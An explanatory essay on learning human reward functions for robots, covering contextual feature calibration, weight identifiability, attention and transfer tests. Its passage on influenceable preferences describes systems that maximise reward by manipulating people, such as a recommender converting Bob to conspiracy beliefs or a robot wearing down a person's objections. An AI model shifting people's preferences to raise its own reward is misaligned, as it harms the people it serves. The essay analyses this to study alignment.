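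Calibrated features can handle this example because each network receives the whole state. The network for uprightness can learn from the person's answers that tilt doesn't matter far from the laptop. Interactions between priorities are harder to represent. For example, a person might assign a penalty of 1 to breaching either of two priorities alone, but 5 to breaching both together. If asked only about distance, this person would say that the robot respects it equally well whether or not it also breaches the other priority. The calibrations would therefore be correct, but the weighted sum would still be wrong. The general formulation of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues allows a more flexible reward on top of the calibrated features, which could represent this person's preferences but would need more preference questions than a weighted sum.

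### Emergencies, menus and changing minds

An emergency seems to change priorities directly. If a robot has to fetch an extinguisher for a fire, most people would sacrifice its gripper to save a few seconds. But with a weight of 1 on speed and 3 on distance from a hot stove, the robot would take the detour around the stove.

Fixed weights can describe this person if speed, as well as stove distance, is calibrated to the context. Speed could have a weight of 10 and stove distance a weight of 3. On an ordinary day, the slow path is almost as good on speed as the fast one, with a value of 0.9 against 1. In an emergency, the slow path's speed value drops to 0.

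| Situation beside a hot stove | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 10 | 10 × 0.9 + 3 × 1 = 12 | detour |
| Emergency | 10 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 10 | 10 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 | shortcut |

On this account, the person always cared a great deal about avoiding harmful delay, but delay is rarely harmful. That sounds right for a fire, but it works only if the designer lets speed depend on context. If the designer treats speed as a plain measurement, and the calibration of stove distance doesn't change in an emergency, then distance needs more weight on an ordinary day and speed needs more in an emergency, so no fixed weights fit both.

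Some shifts in priority have no such justification. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, asked 647 people to pick a seller of the same bathroom scale in two online markets. Sellers 3 and 4 appeared in both markets, but their competitors differed. In one market, 45% of people chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4, but in the other, 25% chose seller 3 and 53% chose seller 4. Li and Zhao attribute such reversals to changes in how much weight people give to price and reputation, to comparisons between similar items, and to the order in which the page displays the items.

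If the options on offer change people's weights, the weights are not stable even when every fact about the two sellers stays the same. But these totals don't prove that any individual's preference reversed. Suppose 46% of people always preferred seller 3 to seller 4, and 54% always preferred seller 4. In the first market, the other sellers could have attracted 14 points of seller 4's supporters and one point of seller 3's. In the second, they could have attracted 21 points of seller 3's supporters and one of seller 4's. This would produce the reported figures without anyone changing their mind. It works only if between 45% and 47% of people prefer seller 3, so shifting weights may well be the more natural explanation. Data on each person's choices in both markets would help to tell the two explanations apart.

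Preferences can also change over time, and the system that serves them may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should obey. The paper extends the Markov decision process so that the person's current way of evaluating things, $\theta_t$, can change at each step. The assistant's actions can then alter both the world and $\theta_t$.

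In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's rating at each moment,

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so over three steps or more it does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly pursue an objective like this when they maximise clicks over time.

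Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences, $R_{\theta_0}$, avoids this result if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he already believes in them when the system learns his reward, the system will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A robot that learns a person's weights once and then freezes them can have the same problem. If the person answered its questions while unusually tired or hurried, the robot would keep acting on the priorities they had then.

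If the reward took Bob's state of mind as another contextual input, it could represent what he wants in each state, but a designer would still have to decide which state's evaluation counts when they conflict. This problem doesn't arise with heat, because the person who wants a detour around a hot stove and the person who wants a shortcut over a cold one agree about both cases.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of making the decision. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that inaction was often the only acceptable option. Under one of the cautious rules, a policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person might come to have. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that such robustness makes alignment trivial without added assumptions about how to evaluate preference change.

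A kitchen robot poses a similar but milder danger. If it kept learning from a person's reactions, it could earn more reward by gradually getting them used to it passing close by. Whether this helps the person or wears down a reasonable objection depends on facts about them that the reward doesn't include.

### Why behaviour in one task cannot settle the question

In the emergency example, we could say either that the person's priorities were fixed at 10 and 3 and urgency made speed matter more, or that the priority on speed rose from 1 to 10. The two descriptions give the same rewards, apart from a constant on ordinary days that affects no choice, so they give the same behaviour.

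This is true in general. Let $w(c)$ be a weight that varies with the context $c$, and let $\phi(x)$ be a plain feature of the option $x$. Then for any fixed weight $\theta$ above zero,

$$w(c)\,\phi(x) = \theta\left[\frac{w(c)}{\theta}\,\phi(x)\right].$$

The left side describes a person whose priority changes with the context while the feature stays fixed, and the right side describes a person with a constant priority and a rescaled feature. For the stove, a weight of $3h$ on distance is the same as a weight of 3 on the calibrated feature $hd$. The two rewards agree in every state, so the robot cannot use demonstrations, corrections or overall preferences within the task to tell them apart, however many it collects.

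Reshaping the feature, as the stove function does, doesn't solve the problem, because we can halve any calibrated feature in one context and double its weight there without changing the reward. Requiring the feature to lie between 0 and 1 fixes its overall scale, but not how much of that range it uses in each context.

Schwarz makes the related point that preferences alone don't reveal which properties a person has reasons to care about. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup counts would predict the same choice.

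Attention adds a further ambiguity. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't generally separate the three. If a person would favour the detour by 2 but attends so little that $\beta$ is 0.25, they pick it 62% of the time. So does a fully attentive person who favours it by only 0.5. Someone who overlooks a faint glow in a picture of a burner can therefore look like someone who hardly cares about heat. Less attention also makes data less informative. The number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows as $1/\beta^2$, so a quarter of the attention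 requires about sixteen times as many.

In a study of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that the strength of responses to the same kind of difference varied sixfold between people. Response times contained information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. Such measurements could help identify attention, but they wouldn't show whether the variation between people came from a priority or from a feature's importance in context.

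Contextual feature queries could fix the split, because they put different contexts on a common scale, but only if people keep their priorities out of their answers. To check this, researchers could ask the same person the same feature queries twice, once while imagining they are in a great hurry and once while imagining they have all day. If people judge stove distance separately from speed, their answers should stay the same apart from ordinary inconsistency.

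The choice between the two descriptions affects what the robot does only when the robot applies what it has learned to another person or task.

### What transfer would reveal

Define a person's trade-off at a given heat as the amount of speed they would give up for one unit of distance from the stove. Under the reward $e + 3hd$, it is 1.5 at half heat and 3 at full heat. If context and priorities are separate, the trade-off of person $p$ in context $c$ is a product,

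$$\tau_p(c) = a_p\,k(c),$$

where $a_p$ depends only on the person's priorities and $k(c)$ only on the context. Heat must then multiply everyone's trade-off by the same factor.

Now take the second person from earlier, who gives speed a weight of 2 instead of 1. Suppose the robot has questioned this person only beside a half-hot stove and measured a trade-off of 0.75. The separation predicts a particular value at full heat, and other accounts predict different ones:

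| Account of what heat does | First person, half heat to full heat | Second person, half heat to full heat | Second person's choice at full heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies everyone's trade-off by the same factor | 1.5 to 3 | 0.75 to 1.5 | detour |
| Adds the same amount to everyone's trade-off | 1.5 to 3 | 0.75 to 2.25 | detour |
| Affects each person differently, and this person not at all | 1.5 to 3 | 0.75 to 0.75 | shortcut |

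The choice between the shortcut and the detour would rule out the account in the last row. Separating the other two accounts requires paths that give up more speed for each unit of distance. A trade-off also stays the same if a person only answers more carefully when the stove is hot, because it is a ratio of two weights at the same heat.

The product can always fit one person's trade-offs, since $k(c)$ can take whatever values they require. With two people and two levels of heat, there are four measurements and three free numbers, so the separation could fail to fit. Ten people and eight levels would give 80 measurements for 17 free numbers.

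Transfer between people could fail even if each person's priorities are stable, because two people may have different but steady views about how heat matters. A stricter test of stability would give one person several tasks with different priorities, such as clearing up at leisure and serving guests who are waiting. The robot would learn the calibration in one task, ask about priorities in the other at a single level of heat, and then predict choices at the remaining levels. Its predictions could be compared with those from a reward whose weights are learned separately for each task and level of heat.

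Success would still fit the causal reading, since heat damages a gripper equally regardless of its owner or the task. To separate concern about distance from concern about damage, researchers could tell participants that the gripper is now heatproof. Participants who wanted only to protect the gripper should then accept the shortcut, while those who dislike an arm above the burner for some other reason should still reject it.

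The data from Forsey-Smerek and colleagues don't yet show whether high-level preferences are stable across contexts. Their simulated people were designed with preferences separate from the effects of context. Their real participants differed over how context should matter, which is little evidence about whether each person's priorities are stable. The study didn't measure how much speed those participants would give up for distance, so its data aren't enough to fill in even a two-by-two table of trade-offs.
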